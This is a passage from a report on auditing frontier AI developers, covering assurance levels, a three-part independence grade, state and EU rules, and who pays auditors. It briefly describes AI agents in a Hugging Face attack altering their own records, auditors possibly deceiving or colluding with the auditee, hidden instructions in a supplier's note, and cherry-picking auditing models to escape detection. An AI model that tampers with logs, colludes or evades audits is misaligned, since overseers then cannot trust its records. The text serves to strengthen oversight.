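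A developer that uses a competitor's model as an auditor needs the competitor's permission to relax the model's safeguards. It may also need permission to use the auditor's verdicts in training, because OpenAI and Anthropic limit the use of their models to build competing ones, and those limits could cover rewarding an agent when the auditor approves its work. The developers would have to agree on both points beforehand.

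### Levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell them apart:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, and can mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
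- At AAL-2 the auditors see more non-public information, take less of what the company says on trust and look at risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked, but is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

By this standard, the 2025 exercise was limited, because OpenAI tested Claude only through a public API and neither company audited the other's organisation. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Such a rule would have applied to the 2025 results, because OpenAI had already replaced the models Anthropic tested with a new one when the results were published.

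The levels mainly describe how much auditors can see and how far they have to trust the company. If auditors have an AI system do their reading, they also have to trust that system. METR's investigators could not rule out deception by their own analysis agents, and deeper access to OpenAI would not have fixed that.

### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading each audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, what the auditor shares with the system it audits, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence unnoticed.

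| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two systems share | Whose tampering would be detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee or its operators | The same model family, tools and hosting | Nobody's, because the evidence is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The agent's |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | Also that of operators and providers who change a record after it is made |
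| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component | Also that of a provider who invents a record from the start |

To reach grade 2 for evidence, an audit needs signed records that an outside party has logged. Grade 3 also requires secure hardware that can show which program produced the records. A conventional program that anyone can rerun may reach grade 3 for sharing, because it contains no trained model.

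The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weakness. A regulator's own auditor can still miss a fault that its model shares with the auditee, and even the best model can't find a fault that someone has erased from the record.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good example. METR and Redwood Research were separate from OpenAI, but OpenAI decided whether to let them in, so control of the auditor scores about a 2. Sharing scores a 0 because GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same family as the attacking agents. The evidence scores at most a 1 because OpenAI supplied the logs, and arguably a 0 because agents had altered some of their own records. The overall grade is therefore 0, even though the investigation was unusually thorough and revealed a great deal.

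Using GLM-5.2 instead would have raised the grade for sharing, but perhaps only to 1. The scheme caps that grade at 1 if either developer withholds where its model came from, including any relevant training data. This rule would affect most audits between competitors, because few leading developers disclose this information. With OpenAI's logs as the evidence, the audit as a whole could not have scored above 1, whichever model was used.

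Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how much the grades might matter for an agent that checks a company's purchases. They consider four kinds of fault: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, an operator who rewrites the log, and collusion between auditor and auditee. In their model, an internal team using ordinary logs and an auditor from the agent's own family finds 5.9% of the faults of the first two kinds that the agent missed, and none of the last two kinds.

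The 5.9% is calculated from assumptions, not measured. Ghanem and Al-Bander put the chance that a same-family auditor catches a fault the agent missed at 9.9%, which depends on their assumed 90% share of common causes. They multiply this by an assumed 60% chance that an internal team reports what the auditor finds (60% × 9.9% = 5.9%). Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out faults the human team would find on its own.

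Under the same assumptions, replacing only the auditor with another developer's model and separate tools would raise the 5.9% to about 31%. The other two faults would still go undetected because the ordinary logs would contain no trace of them. The table shows the share of faults each audit would find in its weakest category.

| Audit | Control, sharing, evidence | Overall grade | Weakest category |
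|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, several developers' models plus a conventional program, secure records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, another developer's model, tamper-evident logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |

If these figures are roughly right, a company gains more by changing the auditing model than by hiring an outside firm that uses the old one. However, the overall grade can be misleading, because the third audit has a lower grade than the fourth but a better result. With a less optimistic assumption about combining several models, the third audit's figure drops to 30.6%, below the fourth's. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a higher grade on one scale can make up for a lower grade on another, and want every audit to publish all three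 grades. The scheme is more useful as a list of questions to ask about an audit than as a way of ranking audits.

### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of frontier developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that, from January 1, 2028, the state's law, SB 315, will oblige frontier developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million to have an independent third party audit their compliance, and to publish a summary of each audit. These audits check whether a company meets its obligations, so a company could pass by running every test it promised to run, even if its model had a hidden fault that none of those tests could find.

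A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by making large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

None of the rules that Ghanem and Al-Bander review addresses which model the auditor uses. The EU's AI Act provides for internal checks of some high-risk systems and outside assessment of others, but it doesn't specify which AI system the assessor should use in either case. It requires automatic logs but doesn't require that they be protected against tampering. ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard for organisations that certify AI management, covers the certifiers' impartiality. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but it defines independence only in terms of the auditor's relationships.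 The Illinois requirement for a third party, as MINT Research describes it, is also about organisations.

An outside firm could therefore satisfy these rules while using the auditee's own model to read all the evidence. Legislators could require auditors to name their models without dictating which ones to use. This would be a very small burden, and readers could then ask whether the model was related to the auditee.

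Conventional auditing has a similar gap. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's Financial Reporting Council found that none of the six largest audit firms formally monitored how its automated tools affected audit quality.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers currently choose the people who examine them. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying Faculty and had admitted in its announcement that this was not how evaluation should work. Experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how others examine their systems. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for embedded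 evaluators.

There are practical arguments for having developers pay for their own audits. They have the money and know what an evaluator would need to see, and companies in other industries routinely pay for their own financial audits. Waiting for a public body to take over could mean years without outside audits. But in the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors became more accurate when they were randomly assigned, paid from a central pool and rechecked, which is a strong reason to change who pays. AI developers could contribute to a similar pool. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying, and for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

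A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it needs a legal right to see the models and protection from politicians who might prefer a particular result. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. In the United States, staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISSI, have been reporting informally to a White House office, and *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) describes concerns about the centre's independence.

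A developer that chooses its auditor may also choose the auditing model, and could then exploit differences between models to avoid detection. Suppose three other developers' models each miss a certain fault 20% of the time, independently. If an overseer uses all three and investigates every flag, the fault escapes only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If the audited developer can run all three privately and publish only the most favorable report, the fault escapes whenever at least one model misses it, which happens 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The more the models' mistakes differ, the more the audited developer gains from this choice. To prevent this, someone else would have to name the auditing models before the audit begins and publish every model's report.
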